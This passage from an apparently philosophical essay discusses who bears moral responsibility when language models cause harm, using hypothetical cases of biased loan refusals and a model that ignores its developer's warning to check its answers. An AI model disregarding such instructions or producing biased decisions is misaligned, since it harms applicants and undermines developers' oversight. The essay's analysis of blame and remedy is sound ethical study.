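*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that we can evaluate what language models produce by moral and other norms, but that the models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. It places responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. If this is right, we can still call the loan decision unfair and the explanation misleading, but we have to delete the table's verdicts on the model. The verdicts on the developer stay much the same, because none of them requires the model to be guilty too.

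Whether the model can be to blame matters most in the case of the ignored warning. If it can, the developer might say that it gave clear instructions and the model disobeyed them. If it can't, the warning is just a safety feature, and the developer has to show that it works. The developer could do so by measuring how often the model checks its answers with and without the warning, which is the same test that Levy's view requires.

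Other people would also have to help repair the harm. Holroyd and colleagues cite Jacobsen's view that people can be complicit in a pattern of exclusion without having done anything particularly wrong, and add that such complicity may justify asking them to help remedy the harm. This could apply to a bank that bought the model in good faith but took part in refusing the loans. Holroyd and colleagues also quote Sie and van Voorst Vader-Bours, who find it reasonable to expect more from people in positions of power.

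In this case, the developer can change the model, but the bank has the applications and knows whom it refused. The developer should therefore find and reduce the bias, and the bank should reconsider the applications that the bias may have affected. An audit would not identify these individually, so the bank would have to reconsider all the close decisions, just as P's department might have to re-mark every essay near a grade boundary.
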